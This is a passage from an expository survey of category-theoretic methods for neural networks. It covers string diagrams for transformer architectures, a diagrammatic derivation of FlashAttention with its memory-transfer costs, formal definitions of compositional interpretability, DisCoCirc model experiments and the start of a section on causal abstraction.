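In *Functor String Diagrams* (2024), Abbott and Zardini give the mathematics behind this convention. An axis wire of size n represents a functor that turns a data type into n copies of that type, and a function into the same function applied to every copy. The functor preserves composition because applying $f$ and then $g$ to each copy is the same as applying $f$ to every copy and then $g$ to every copy. This works for any function, so softmax doesn't need the kind of bubble that Taylor had to add to tensor diagrams.

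In a tensor diagram, two boxes on different wires can always slide past each other, but this rule fails for nonlinear operations. For example, in an array with rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), picking the largest entry in each row and adding the results gives 1 + 1 = 2, while adding the rows first gives (1, 1), whose largest entry is 1. Joyal and Street's theorem guarantees that every deformation of an ordinary string diagram gives a valid equation. Abbott and Zardini therefore drop this requirement and justify each graphical rule by its own algebraic law. Ordinary string diagrams remain available as a special case, but anyone who wants to prove something about a whole transformer has to know which slides are valid under these laws.

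### Broadcasting as a defined operation

Computers also could not work with Abbott's original diagrams. In *Weaves, Wires, and Morphisms*, Abbott and Zardini (2026) supply definitions that correspond to both diagrams and code. They consider broadcasting the main thing that existing descriptions leave out. In the example above, softmax takes an array of n × x numbers and returns another, so its type is $\mathbb{R}^{nx} \to \mathbb{R}^{nx}$, which fits both drawings equally well.

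Their definition has three steps. It separates the array into slices along the repeated axis, applies the operation to every slice, and joins the results. If $a$ is the input array and $a[i,:]$ is its row $i$, softmax along the rows is

$$F(a)[i,:] = \mathrm{softmax}(a[i,:]).$$

A *weave* records which axes an operation repeats over and which it acts on. For softmax along the rows, it marks n as repeated and x as the target. If an operation has several inputs, the definition must also specify which slice of each input to use. Matrix multiplication, for example, is a dot product repeated over the rows of the first matrix and the columns of the second. Entry $(i, j)$ of the result uses row $i$ of the first matrix and column $j$ of the second.

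Abbott and Zardini call this kind of selection a *reindexing*. A reindexing can move, copy or drop entries but does no arithmetic. Their central law is that a reindexing along a repeated axis can be applied before or after any deterministic operation with the same result. Take the array from the previous section, whose rows (0, ln 3) and (0, 0) become (0.25, 0.75) and (0.5, 0.5) under softmax. We can duplicate the first row before or after the softmax and get the same three rows. But if we duplicate the first column before the softmax, the top row becomes (0, 0, ln 3) and then (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), whereas duplicating it afterwards gives (0.25, 0.25, 0.75), which no longer adds up to one. The order matters along x but not along n, so a notation that does not distinguish the two axes cannot support this sort of proof.

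Copying the output of a deterministic operation gives the same result as copying its input and applying the operation to each copy. This law does not hold for random operations, just as writing down one coin toss twice differs from tossing the coin twice. Abbott and Zardini built their framework on a Markov category, so its rules allow this substitution for softmax but not for dropout, which sets random entries to zero during training.

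### Proving that convolution respects translation

Their main example of a proof concerns convolution, an operation common in image recognition that applies the same small set of weights at every position of the input. In one dimension, with weights $L[k]$, it computes

$$y[i] = \sum_k L[k]\, x[i+k].$$

We can split convolution into a reindexing, $z[i,k] = x[i+k]$, which cuts the input into overlapping windows, and a weighted sum over each window. The claim is that convolution is *equivariant* to translation, which means that shifting the input by $t$ positions shifts the output by $t$ positions.

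Let the shifted input be $x'[i] = x[i+t]$. Its windows are

$$z'[i,k] = x'[i+k] = x[(i+k)+t] = x[(i+t)+k] = z[i+t,k],$$

so shifting the input has the same effect as shifting the list of windows. The weighted sum repeats over the window positions $i$, so the shift can slide past it as well, which gives $y'[i] = y[i+t]$. In the diagram, the translation is a small hexagon that moves along the position wire from one side of the convolution to the other. For example, with weights (−1, 1), the input (1, 2, 4, 7) gives the differences (1, 2, 3). If we drop the first number and start from (2, 4, 7), we get (2, 3), which is the old output moved by one place.

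This result is standard in textbooks, but the proof is useful because it does not use the linearity of the weighted sum. It works for any deterministic function of a window, including an MLP with ReLU. Unlike the path expansion, this equation holds for nonlinear layers, because translation moves whole windows without splitting the input of a nonlinear function. By the same law, reordering the tokens before an MLP gives the same result as reordering them afterwards, for any weights. Such equations constrain how a layer treats different positions, but they do not determine what it computes at any given position.

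### What the software does

Abbott and Zardini implement the framework in two packages, *pyncd* in Python and *tsncd* in TypeScript. A user builds an architecture in Python and sends it to the TypeScript package, which draws it. To define attention, the user joins four operations: multiplying queries by keys, the softmax, the mask that hides later positions, and multiplying by the values. Each operation starts with axes of unspecified size. When the user joins two operations, pyncd matches their axes and treats each matched pair as a single axis.

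In this example, pyncd identifies five sizes left to choose: the numbers of queries, heads and keys, the feature size shared by the queries and keys, and the feature size of the values. The two feature sizes need not be equal, and pyncd distinguishes them automatically, whereas Chiang and colleagues did so by naming them.

This amounts to a well-formedness check that also infers missing shapes. But pyncd repairs some mismatches instead of reporting them. If two operations have different numbers of axes, it tries repeating one over the extra axes. If one operation takes more arrays than the other supplies, it passes the additional arrays through unchanged. This is convenient for users who know what they want to build, but a user who has made a mistake may get a valid description of the wrong network.

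Once the user has chosen the sizes, pyncd can compile the description into a runnable PyTorch module. Abbott and Zardini compiled an attention block with 8 heads and token vectors of 1,024 entries, then compared it with one they had written by hand. They gave both blocks the same weights and the same random batch of inputs, and the outputs were exactly equal. This is good evidence that the compiler handled this block correctly, but a guarantee for every architecture would require a proof about the compiler.

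The software can also convert a description into a hypergraph, which records only the boxes and their connections. Two descriptions that differ only in the order of independent steps then become the same graph, so nobody has to apply the interchange law by hand. Abbott and Zardini intend these graphs to support rewrite rules, which would replace part of a network with an equivalent part.

Their largest example is DeepSeek-V3, a language model that a Chinese company released in late 2024. In its *mixture-of-experts* layers, a gate chooses a few of many MLPs for each token. They draw such a layer in two ways. In one drawing, the token passes only through the chosen MLPs, while in the other it passes through all of them before the selection. The results are the same because selection is a reindexing, but only the first version is practical to run, so the equality is useful to engineers.

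The description also mistakenly repeats the layers 27 times, whereas DeepSeek-V3 has 61. No such algebra could reveal this mistake, because each layer takes in and returns arrays of the same shape, so any number of repetitions is well formed. Finding it requires comparing the description with the actual model.

### FlashAttention as a test of practical use

Abbott and Zardini think the most valuable next step is to automatically derive kernels, the low-level programs that run on a graphics processor (GPU), but they leave this to future work. In *FlashAttention on a Napkin* (2024), they had already derived a kernel, or at least a detailed sketch of one, by hand. That derivation is the best available test of whether the diagrams are useful for more than description.

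A GPU has a large, slow memory and small, fast memories next to the processing units. A straightforward attention program writes the full table of scores to slow memory, reads it back for the softmax, writes the result, and reads that back to average the values. For long texts, these transfers can take more time than the arithmetic. In 2022, Tri Dao and colleagues avoided these transfers with FlashAttention, which works through the keys and values in small blocks and never stores the full table. It ran about six times as fast as the standard PyTorch version.

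The diagrams represent memory by colour. An array in slow memory is black and one in fast memory is orange, so each change of colour is a transfer whose cost one can read off the wire labels. The derivation begins with the fact that a program can compute a softmax followed by a weighted average one batch at a time. It has to keep only the largest score so far, $m$, the sum of the exponentials, $z$, and the weighted total, $o$. When a new score $s$ and value $v$ arrive, the program sets $m' = \max(m, s)$ and updates the other two:

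$$z' = e^{m-m'} z + e^{s-m'}, \qquad o' = e^{m-m'} o + e^{s-m'} v .$$

The final result is $o/z$. If the scores are 0 and ln 3 and the values are 4 and 8, the softmax weights are 0.25 and 0.75, so the average should be 7. After the first score, $m = 0$, $z = 1$ and $o = 4$. After the second, $z = 1/3 + 1 = 4/3$ and $o = 4/3 + 8 = 28/3$, so $o/z = 7$.

Abbott and Zardini then prove that if a program can process one axis in batches, adding an operation before it or repeating it over a new axis preserves that ability, provided that the batched axis remains. Adding the multiplication of queries by keys and repeating the program over all queries gives the whole attention computation. Finally, they relabel the query axis with a group size, $g$, which assigns each group of queries to its own processor.

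The cost follows from the labels. Let there be $q$ queries and $x$ keys, all vectors having $d$ entries. Each group loads its own queries and saves its outputs, which is $2gd$ numbers, and also reads every key and value, which is another $2xd$. There are $q/g$ groups. If fast memory has room for $M$ numbers and the queries and outputs take up most of it, the largest possible group size is about $M/2d$, and the total is

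$$H = 2qd + \frac{4qxd^2}{M}.$$

For 8,192 queries, 8,192 keys, vectors of 128 entries and room for 65,536 numbers, this comes to about 69 million transfers, compared with about 273 million for the straightforward program.

The formula also implies that storing each number in half as many bytes can make attention's transfers up to four times as fast, because each number takes half as long to move and fast memory holds twice as many of them. For large matrix multiplications, the corresponding factor is about 2.8.

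Abbott and Zardini turn this sketch into a program for a particular chip by expanding the diagram into a loop and marking the operations that the chip's matrix units can perform. They then add the chip's restrictions on array sizes and list the variables that must fit in memory. They target a simplified model of Nvidia's Hopper GPUs, in which the two matrix multiplications take 2 and 4 clock cycles per thread and the exponentials, computed by a separate unit, take about 4. If the exponentials run entirely in parallel with the multiplications, only the multiplications' 6 cycles count, and the predicted speed is 1.32 quadrillion operations per second.

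Abbott and Zardini call this figure ideal because it leaves out delays and the overhead of the matrix units. FlashAttention-3, the 2024 version for Hopper, reached 1.2 quadrillion operations per second in tests with 8-bit numbers. The two figures are not directly comparable because the derived program uses 8-bit numbers for only one of its multiplications. The derived program also needs more variables than FlashAttention-3, which rearranges data inside the matrix units in a way that the diagrams cannot yet express.

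Explaining the speed of existing programs is a better test of the performance model. FlashAttention-3 achieved 75% of the chip's maximum speed with 16-bit numbers and 60% with 8-bit numbers. Abbott and Zardini find that their model gives both percentages if softmax takes 66% longer than its ideal time. It is encouraging that one assumed number accounts for two measurements, but they chose it after seeing the results. They also mention a rival explanation, the overhead of working on small blocks, and call for experiments to decide between the two explanations.

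The paper re-derives a known algorithm. It starts from the running softmax, which was already central to FlashAttention, and its theorem explains how to extend that idea to the rest of attention. The paper adds a shorter route from the idea to a program and a formula for resource use that engineers can apply to variants. Abbott and Zardini report that the technique has since produced new algorithms for other forms of attention. These gains are in speed, and the network still computes the same function.

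The formula for $H$ gives the number of transfers one algorithm needs with the best group size, but these diagrams leave open whether another algorithm could need fewer. In *The I/O Complexity of Attention, or How Optimal is Flash Attention?*, Saha and Ye (2024) give a conventional proof that when $M$ is at least $d^2$, no algorithm can reduce the number of transfers by more than a constant factor. They use a pebble game from 1981, played on a graph of the computation. A red pebble marks a number in fast memory, and a blue pebble marks a number in slow memory. At most $M$ pebbles can be red, and each change between the colours counts as a transfer.

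With $N$ queries and $N$ keys, attention has to compute $N^2$ scores. Saha and Ye show that a program can compute at most about $M^2/d^2$ of them for every $M$ transfers, so it needs about $N^2d^2/M^2$ rounds of $M$ transfers, or $N^2d^2/M$ transfers in total. This total grows in the same way as the second term of $H$. They also extend the bound to programs that use faster matrix multiplication, and for memories smaller than $d^2$ they find an algorithm that beats FlashAttention. Diagrams made it easier to find and describe a good algorithm. The proof that no better one exists also represents the computation as a graph, but it works by counting and needs no category theory.

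### Comparing architectures that are not equal

So far, every valid change to a diagram has preserved the function. Researchers who design networks usually want to compare architectures that compute different functions, such as a layer with and without a connection that adds its input to its output, and an equation cannot relate the two. *On the Anatomy of Attention* (Khatri, Laakkonen and colleagues, 2024) adds a rewrite rule for such comparisons. Its diagrams use Cartesian products, with labels for axes and dashed boxes around operations that repeat in parallel. Some of the boxes stand for *universal approximators*, networks that can come arbitrarily close to any continuous function if they are large enough and have suitable weights.

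The rule lets anyone replace a universal approximator with a more specific diagram that has the same inputs and outputs. For instance, a box that could compute any function of a query and a key can become a dot product. The replacement may itself contain universal approximators, so one architecture can be derived from another in several steps. Khatri and colleagues use this to retrace how the transformer developed from an earlier form of attention, and to arrange many variants in a family tree. Each step represents a design choice, and the networks before and after it generally compute different functions.

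Khatri and colleagues also used the diagrams to set up an experiment. They identified components that recur in published forms of attention, listed every way to combine up to five of them, and removed trivial duplicates by rewriting. This left 14 mechanisms, including the standard one and a less computationally demanding version known as linear attention. The structure of the mechanism did not seem to affect performance on the task they tested.

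That result is interesting because so much research goes into new variants of attention, but one task is not enough to show that structure never matters. The diagrams helped make the list complete, but the comparison itself required training and testing. The rewrite rule is also less informative about trained networks than it may appear, because universal approximation concerns what a network could compute with the right weights. Once training has fixed the weights, the box computes one particular function, and replacing it with a dot product is justified only if that function is close to a dot product.

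### Weights as an extra input

In these frameworks, the architecture is a function of its weights as well as of its data. Abbott and Zardini use a construction called *Para*, which treats the weights as an additional input and hides it from the main diagram. When two layers are composed, their hidden inputs accumulate alongside. Applied to the two-neuron network from the first section, this gives

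$$N(a, b, x) = a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-x),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the weights. It is then possible to prove, for every $a$ and $b$, that doubling $x$ doubles the output. The circuit claim was that the network returns $x$ unchanged, and this is nearly true only because training happened to produce 0.98 and −1.01.

Bruno Gavranović and colleagues make the broadest claim for this style of work in a 2024 position paper, *Categorical Deep Learning is an Algebraic Theory of All Architectures*. Crescenzi presents categorical deep learning as a way to connect neural networks with classical computer science that can inform the design of new architectures. Gavranović and colleagues aim to cover all architectures, as their title indicates, but even complete success would leave $a$ and $b$ as variables.

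Equalities proved about architectures can still help researchers who study trained networks. FlashAttention never stores the full attention pattern, which Elhage and colleagues recorded and held fixed in their experiments. A researcher can measure the pattern in a slower program that does store it and apply the findings to a model that runs on FlashAttention, because both programs compute the same function apart from rounding. Without a proof of this equality, the researcher would have to test it.

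Abbott and Zardini limit their framework to architectures. They write that the "black-box" behaviour of neural networks "can be separated from the study of architectures in isolation". A circuit claim concerns that behaviour. To express one formally, researchers would need a second diagram for the proposed explanation and a definition of when the trained network matches it.

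## The case for defining explanations by category theory

Ward Gauderis, Thomas Dooms and colleagues make the strongest claim for category theory in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, a workshop paper from May 2026. They argue that nobody can objectively verify, compare or compose mechanistic explanations without a formal framework. They use category theory to define what an explanation is and when a network matches it.

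The argument starts with how a researcher divides the network into parts, because all later descriptions and tests depend on that division. Suppose one component outputs $100a + b$, another outputs $-100a + b$, and a later layer adds them. "Mostly a multiple of $a$" accurately describes each component, but the sum is $2b$, and $b$ appears in neither description. Gauderis and colleagues conclude that the parts of an explanation have to recombine into the whole. They also want the explanation to match the network's internal steps and to be as short as possible.

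### Earlier categorical definitions

*String Diagrams for Layered Explanations* (Lobski and Zanasi, 2022) treats an explanation as a translation between levels of detail. A biologist can draw a cell's mitochondria as one box that supplies energy, or open the box and draw the chemical pathway inside it. Lobski and Zanasi put both drawings into a single formal language, in which a researcher can translate one part of a diagram and leave the rest alone. This would suit neural networks, where researchers seldom understand more than a few components. But the paper's examples come from biology, electrical circuits and concurrent programs, and its explanations replace a process with a more detailed one, whereas a circuit claim usually replaces a large number of weights with a short description.

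*Categorical Foundation of Explainable AI* (Barbiero, Fioravanti and colleagues, 2023) defines an explanation as a set of sentences in a formal language, or as a mathematical structure that gives such sentences their meaning. In one example, the sentence is the rule "if it flies and is not an animal, it is a plane", and the structure is the rule's truth table. The definition covers many existing methods. Because it doesn't require the sentences to be true of the network, it can be used to classify explanations but not to tell good ones from bad ones.

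The framework of Gauderis and colleagues builds most directly on *Towards Compositional Interpretability for XAI* (explainable AI), by Tull, Lorenz and colleagues (2024). Tull and colleagues introduced the compositional model, which pairs a string diagram with a functor. They show that decision trees, linear models, transformers and causal models all fit this definition, so fitting it is not enough to make a model interpretable. Interpretability also requires a mapping from the model to "human-friendly" terms. Part of this mapping gives meanings to wires and boxes. For example, a wire might stand for brightness. Another part gives meanings to values, so that 0 on that wire means dark and 1 means bright.

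If a model has enough components with such meanings, people can explain its behaviour by reasoning about the diagram. They can show that an input doesn't influence an output because no path connects them. They can also replace part of the diagram and work out what changes, or derive facts about the outputs from equations that the boxes satisfy. Decision trees allow this because their designers chose boxes with clear meanings. Transformers typically don't because, as Tull and colleagues note, nobody has given their attention heads a meaning in advance.

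### Two ways to label a box

Gauderis and colleagues turn this into a condition that an explanation can fail. They define a compositional model as $M = (D, S, C, [\![\cdot]\!])$, where $D$ is the string diagram, $S$ is the category of all diagrams built from its wires and boxes, and $C$ is a category of meanings, such as functions between vector spaces. The double brackets denote the functor from $S$ to $C$. For a box $f$, $[\![f]\!]$ is the function it computes after training.

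A *compositional interpretation* adds a vocabulary $H$ of terms that people understand and two maps into it. The map $I_S$ gives labels to parts of the diagram, and the map $I_C$ gives labels to functions. The two maps have to satisfy

$$I_S = I_C \circ [\![\cdot]\!].$$

In words, labelling a box directly must give the same result as looking up the function it computes and labelling that function. Suppose two boxes in different layers both double their input, and a researcher calls one "doubling" and the other "adding two" because those labels seemed to suit the layers. Both boxes compute the same function, so $I_C$ gives them the same label, and the researcher's labels violate the condition. In a short version of the paper for a workshop on computational creativity, Gauderis and colleagues write that the condition rules out "just-so stories that fit behaviour alone".

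The condition alone, however, is easy to satisfy, because a researcher can choose any $I_C$ and then define $I_S$ by the equation. If $I_C$ labels everything "a mathematical function", so does $I_S$, and the two maps agree. Gauderis and colleagues acknowledge that this interpretation is valid but trivial. The commuting condition ensures that the labels are consistent with one another, but something else has to make them informative.

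### Checking components as well as outputs

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's remedy, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, is a stronger version of an idea from philosophy of science. They argue that neural networks contain implicit explanations that researchers can extract. They call an explanation of a network *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that its intermediate values match the network's activations. An explanation that matches only the outputs is *behaviourally* faithful.

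*Compositional faithfulness* requires that someone who has only the labels can reconstruct what each component does. Formally, there has to be a map $I_C^*$ from the vocabulary $H$ back to functions such that, for every box $f$,

$$d\big([\![f]\!],\; I_C^*(I_S(f))\big) \le \varepsilon .$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two functions, and $\varepsilon$ is the largest error the researcher will accept. The label "a mathematical function" now fails, because nobody could tell from it whether to reconstruct doubling or ReLU.

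A small example shows what this adds to a check of outputs. A network doubles its input and then adds two. A proposed explanation is "add one, then double". Both compute $2x + 2$, so no test of outputs could ever distinguish them. On the input 3, the intermediate values differ:

| | Network | Explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 3 |
| After the first component | 6 | 4 |
| Output | 8 | 8 |

The first component fails the check with an error of 2. The second also fails, because it turns 6 into 8 while the explanation's second step would turn 6 into 12. The errors cancel in the output, but they would matter to someone who wanted to edit the network. If the second component were removed, for example, the network would return 6, while the explanation predicts 4.

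The result also depends on which inputs $d$ covers. On the input 1, the network and the explanation agree at every step, with 2 in the middle and 4 at the end. If all inputs lie between 0.9 and 1.1, the first components differ by at most 0.1 and the second by at most 0.2, so the wrong explanation passes with a tolerance of 0.2. Gauderis and colleagues let researchers choose the inputs because explanations often need to hold only for realistic data. They add that $d$ can include the unusual internal values that interventions produce, which would make the check stricter.

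In the two-neuron network from the first section, a label such as "passes on positive numbers unchanged" reconstructs to $\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$, but the component computes $0.98\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. For inputs between −1 and 1, the error is at most 0.02. Someone has to prove a bound if $d$ is the largest error over a whole range, as here, or run the network and measure $d$ if it is an average over sampled data. The definition specifies which functions to compare, but the comparison is a check that experimentalists already use.

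Gauderis and colleagues also state that matching every component guarantees matching the whole. The guarantee is exact when $\varepsilon$ is zero, but otherwise later components can enlarge small errors from earlier ones.

A faithful explanation can also be trivial. A researcher could label every box with a complete list of its weights, which would allow perfect reconstruction but explain nothing. To exclude such explanations, the framework has to reward short ones.

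### Measuring the length of an explanation

The principle of *minimum description length*, a mathematical version of Occam's razor, is to choose the description that takes the fewest bits to write down, including any corrections needed to recover the data. Gauderis and colleagues treat the network's function as the data and the explanation as its description. They fix the acceptable error in advance and look for the shortest explanation that stays within it, rather than trading accuracy against length.

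Nobody knows how to count the bits in a human explanation directly, so they use a substitute, the *compositional description length*:

$$L(M, I_S) = \underbrace{L(D) + \sum_f L([\![f]\!])}_{L^{\mathrm{rep}}(M)} \;+\; \underbrace{L(I_C)}_{L^{\mathrm{int}}(M, I_C)} .$$

The *representation complexity* $L^{\mathrm{rep}}$ is the length of the description of the wiring and the function in each box, and it depends only on the model and the chosen code. The *interpretation complexity* $L^{\mathrm{int}}$ is the length of the description of how those functions correspond to human terms, which depends on the reader.

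They prove that this total is never smaller than $L(I_S(D))$, the length of the shortest description of the explanation. By the commuting condition, applying $I_C$ to the network's function gives the explanation. The shortest description of a map's result is no longer than the descriptions of the map and its input combined. Because the functor preserves composition, the shortest description of the whole function is no longer than the descriptions of its pieces and how they connect combined. Adding these lengths gives the formula.

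A researcher can then shorten the description by *syntactic refinement*, which replaces each box with a diagram of simpler boxes that computes the same function. Formally, a refinement is a functor $R$ from the old diagrams to the new ones with $[\![\cdot]\!] = [\![\cdot]\!]' \circ R$. A refinement is *compressive* if it does not increase $L^{\mathrm{rep}}$. In practice, Gauderis and colleagues relax the equation and require only that the new network's overall function stays within a tolerance of the old network's.

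Their worked example is a linear classifier that takes 64 input features and returns four scores, two for animals and two for colours. Each weight counts as 8 bits, and each box or wire as 16. As a single matrix, the classifier has 4 × 64 = 256 weights, one box and two wires, for a total of 2,096 bits. A more detailed diagram sends 32 of the inputs through a hidden layer of four numbers. The animal part uses this layer, and the colour part uses both the layer and the other 32 inputs. This diagram has 208 weights and ten boxes and wires, for a total of 1,824 bits. Cutting the wire from the hidden layer to the colour part removes eight weights and one wire, which reduces the total to 1,744 bits and shows that the classifier handles animals and colours separately.

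Cutting the wire preserves the function only if those eight weights are zero. The example assumes they are, but in a trained network someone would have to check, and would probably find small nonzero values.

Once only the animal part uses the hidden layer, the two matrices on that path can also be multiplied into one with 2 × 32 = 64 weights, which shortens the description of the whole classifier to 1,136 bits. This is by far the shortest description, but it leaves out the four hidden numbers that the network computes. Compression can therefore work against explaining a network's internal steps.

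Refinement creates a similar problem for the doubling example. Suppose a researcher starts with the whole network as one box that computes $2x + 2$. "Double, then add two" and "add one, then double" are both valid refinements of this box, and each gives a faithful explanation of its own diagram. The check on components can reject the wrong explanation only if the diagram already shows the steps the network takes.

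Gauderis and colleagues are open about this trade-off. They compare existing interpretability methods by how closely each one has to follow the original network:

| Method | What has to match | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Saliency maps, which mark the influential parts of an input | No internal structure | Different mechanisms behind the same function |
| Analysis of attention heads | The parts are the network's own | Functions that spread over several heads or share one |
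| Transcoders, which are sparse substitutes for single layers | Each component | Patterns that span several components |
| Attribution graphs, which trace influences through a substitute network | The overall function | Which original component does what |
| Transformers trained with most weights at zero | Nothing, since the new network is itself the object of study | How an existing network works |

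This comparison is one of the framework's more useful results. It shows what a researcher gives up by switching methods, which is hard to see when each method has its own vocabulary.

### What the parsimony criterion guarantees

A shorter diagram may have boxes that are harder to understand. The *parsimony criterion* states when compression is still worthwhile. If $M'$ is a compressive refinement of $M$, then the total description length does not increase if and only if

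$$L^{\mathrm{rep}}(M) - L^{\mathrm{rep}}(M') \;\ge\; L^{\mathrm{int}}(M', I_C) - L^{\mathrm{int}}(M, I_C).$$

The proof rearranges the definition. The total is the sum of the bits needed for representation and for interpretation, so it doesn't grow as long as one falls by at least as much as the other rises. For example, a refinement that saves 80 bits of representation passes if it adds 50 bits of interpretation but fails if it adds 100.

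The paper's abstract describes this as a guarantee of "more concise, human-aligned explanations", but the criterion establishes less than that because it concerns only an upper bound on the explanation's length. If the bound falls from 2,000 bits to 1,800, the shortest explanation could still grow from 1,000 bits to 1,200. Applying the criterion also requires a value for $L^{\mathrm{int}}$, which the paper provides no procedure for measuring. The worked example relies instead on a plausible judgement that separating colours from animals does not make the classifier harder to interpret.

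Gauderis and colleagues try to close this gap with a code chosen to give short descriptions to models with properties people tend to find interpretable, such as few connections or few dimensions. If shorter descriptions under this code always go with easier interpretation, every compressive refinement meets the criterion. This is correct, but designing such a code requires knowing which models people find easier to interpret, which is what the framework was supposed to measure.

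Their reason for optimism is Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture, the weak principle of *explanatory optimism*, which holds roughly that people can understand most of the important behaviour of a system that has implicit explanatory knowledge. If a network succeeds by exploiting real regularities, and people think in terms of the same regularities, then compressing the network should expose concepts that people recognize.

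A sceptic could object that the human side of the framework remains informal. Tull and colleagues call their definition of an interpretation semi-formal, and Gauderis and colleagues define $H$ only as a collection of human-interpretable terms. Neither paper gives a test for whether a term counts as human-interpretable. So the objective part of the check begins only after someone has chosen the terms and decided which function each one stands for.

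Gauderis and colleagues reply that none of their formal results assume explanatory optimism. A researcher who doubts it can adopt it as a working hope, and if it is wrong, the result is a less efficient code. They also argue that if a network's parts have no simpler interpretation, compression with a suitable code will fail, which will reveal this. The first reply is convincing about the theorems, but it means they don't establish whether real networks have short, understandable explanations. The second is weaker, because compression could also fail when the search is poor or the code favors the wrong properties. They also concede that ordinary description length assumes a reader with unlimited computing power, which is a bad model of a person.

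The paper reports no experiment on a trained network. Gauderis and colleagues limit their work to decomposition, and write that describing and validating components "require separate treatment". That is a lot to leave out of a framework meant to make explanations verifiable. They regard the framework as a source of candidate explanations, which researchers could then test with methods such as causal abstraction.

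### Text models built as diagrams

Researchers have run experiments on models built as string diagrams from the start. The main examples use DisCoCirc, a framework in which the grammar of a text determines the wiring. Each person or object in a story gets a wire, each verb is a box on the wires of the people or objects it involves, and training determines what the boxes do. These models are compositional by design, and their boxes have natural labels because they are words.

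In *Scalable and interpretable quantum natural language processing*, Duneau, Bruhn and colleagues (2024) trained DisCoCirc models on simple stories about people walking. A story might say that Bob walks north, Alice walks south and Bob follows Alice. The question is whether two people are going in the same direction. The boxes were small quantum circuits, mostly simulated on ordinary computers. Each person's wire carried one qubit, whose state is a point on or inside a sphere. In the version with two directions, north and south ended up near opposite poles.

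The models trained on stories with at most 8 people, and their accuracy did not decline on stories with 9 to 20 people, although the researchers had also used those stories to choose among trained models. The researchers then ran 129 stories with 21 to 30 people on a quantum computer, using the two-direction model, and again found no significant drop in accuracy. Small transformers trained on the same data and the language model GPT-4 did no better than guessing on the larger stories. However, the DisCoCirc models had an advantage because they received the grammatical structure of every story and the researchers had built in some meanings, such as defining "goes in the opposite direction of" as "follows" and then "turns around". The comparison is also not evidence about current language models, which are far more capable than GPT-4.

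More relevantly, inspecting two of the boxes let the researchers predict a failure that their accuracy figures did not reveal. In the two-direction model, "turns around" should rotate the qubit by 180 degrees, so that an even number of turns cancels out. Instead, thirty turns in a row had about the same effect as one, which implies an error of about 6 degrees per turn. The box for "follows" usually corrects this error, because it pushes the state back towards the nearest pole. After more than 15 uninterrupted turns, though, the nearest pole is the wrong one, so the model should fail on stories with that many turns in a row.

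In the version with four directions, the inspection changed their view of the model. Four directions require two bits of information, but measuring one qubit can reliably distinguish only two states. The trained model had placed north close to west and south close to east, and its "follows" box treated each pair as one direction. The model also failed an equation that a correct model should satisfy: if Alice turns left and Bob then follows her, the result should be the same as if Bob follows her and both then turn left. Its accuracy had looked good because few stories ended with people at right angles to each other.

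Duneau and colleagues tested this diagnosis by adding a sentence to the end of each story. Adding "turns left" or "turns right" lowered overall accuracy, as they expected, because it left more pairs of people at right angles. Adding "follows" raised accuracy to 100%. This is good evidence for the categorical view, because the researchers used an equation between labelled components to find an error that ordinary testing had missed, and a further experiment supported their explanation.

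### Compositional form and correct behaviour

*Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models* (Duneau, 2025) examines what a compositional design guarantees. A functor could send every sentence to the same meaning, which would make a model compositional but useless. Duneau therefore distinguishes between models built from a diagram, which are *syntactically* compositional, and models that only behave as if they were, which are *semantically* compositional. A large lookup table could be semantically compositional if its answers happened to follow the rules, but a diagram would not explain how it produced them, so Duneau tries to explain only models that actually run as diagrams.

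The experiments used stories in which people move between rooms and pick up or drop objects, with questions such as "Is Bill in the kitchen?" Duneau compared quantum circuits, which combine wires by tensor product, with neural networks, which combine them by direct sum. One test used longer stories than the training data, another replaced words with synonyms, and a third paired people and places in new ways. The score for each test penalizes a drop in accuracy from training to test data:

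$$\text{score} = \big(1 - 2\max(0,\ \mathrm{acc}_{\text{train}} - \mathrm{acc}_{\text{test}})\big)\cdot \mathrm{acc}_{\text{train}} .$$

A model with 95% accuracy in training and 75% on the test, for instance, scores (1 − 0.4) × 0.95 = 0.57.

On longer stories and synonyms, both the quantum and the neural models reached about 90–97% in training and 70–80% on the test. Their scores were about 0.52 for longer stories and 0.65 for synonyms. With new pairings, the quantum models scored above 0.6 and the neural ones at most 0.5. The nonlinear neural model did no better than random guessing on the test data, even though it was built from a diagram and a functor like all the others. Compositional design lets parts be reused in new combinations, but training still has to give them the right functions.

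Duneau then investigated why the quantum model did worse on longer stories by measuring how much the results overlapped for diagram fragments that should be equivalent or should differ. For a question about the park, "Andrew goes to the kitchen, then to the park" should be equivalent to "Andrew goes to the park", giving an overlap near 1, but the measured overlap was about 0.5. The order in which Andrew and Clara arrived at the park also mattered when it should not have. The fragments in which Andrew or Clara went to the park should have differed when compared relative to the statement that Andrew was there, but they looked much alike.

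From such comparisons, Duneau concluded that the model was answering something closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?" If so, the model should make errors when someone else has gone to the place the question asks about, which happens more often in longer stories. To check this prediction, Duneau sorted the stories by how many sentences mentioned that place. The model tended to answer wrongly when another person was there, most often with a false "yes".

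This method does not require anyone to visualize individual boxes, so it could apply to larger models than those in the earlier study. Duneau also suggests adapting it to neural versions of DisCoCirc. But the method depends on having fragments with known meanings. A DisCoCirc model has a box for "follows" because its designers put one there, and a researcher can run that box alone and compare it with the word's meaning. A transformer's boxes are heads and layers, and none of them has to correspond to a concept like following. Researchers first have to propose which parts of the transformer carry the concept, then test whether changing those parts has the expected effect.

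## Causal tests of circuits in categorical form

Causal abstraction is the most developed theory of such tests. It treats the network as a causal model, which is a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. It then compares the network with a much smaller causal model that expresses the proposed explanation. The explanation is correct if every intervention on the small model has the same effect as the corresponding intervention on the network. Researchers in causal inference developed the idea in the late 2010s. In the 2025 paper *Causal Abstraction*, Atticus Geiger and colleagues argue that the theory can serve as a foundation for mechanistic interpretability, and use it to describe circuit analysis, sparse autoencoders and many other methods.

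### Swapping one hidden value

Suppose a network adds three numbers by computing a hidden value $h = a + b$ and returning $h + c$. The explanation is a small model that computes $S = a + b$ and returns $S + c$, and the claim is that $h$ plays the role of $S$.

To test this, we need two inputs, a base and a source. On the base input (1, 2, 3), the network computes $h = 3$ and returns 6. On the source input (4, 5, 6), it computes $h = 9$ and returns 15. An *interchange intervention* runs the network on the base input again but replaces $h$ with its value from the source. The network now returns 9 + 3 = 12. The explanation also gives 12 when $S$ comes from the source and $c$ from the base, so the claim passes.

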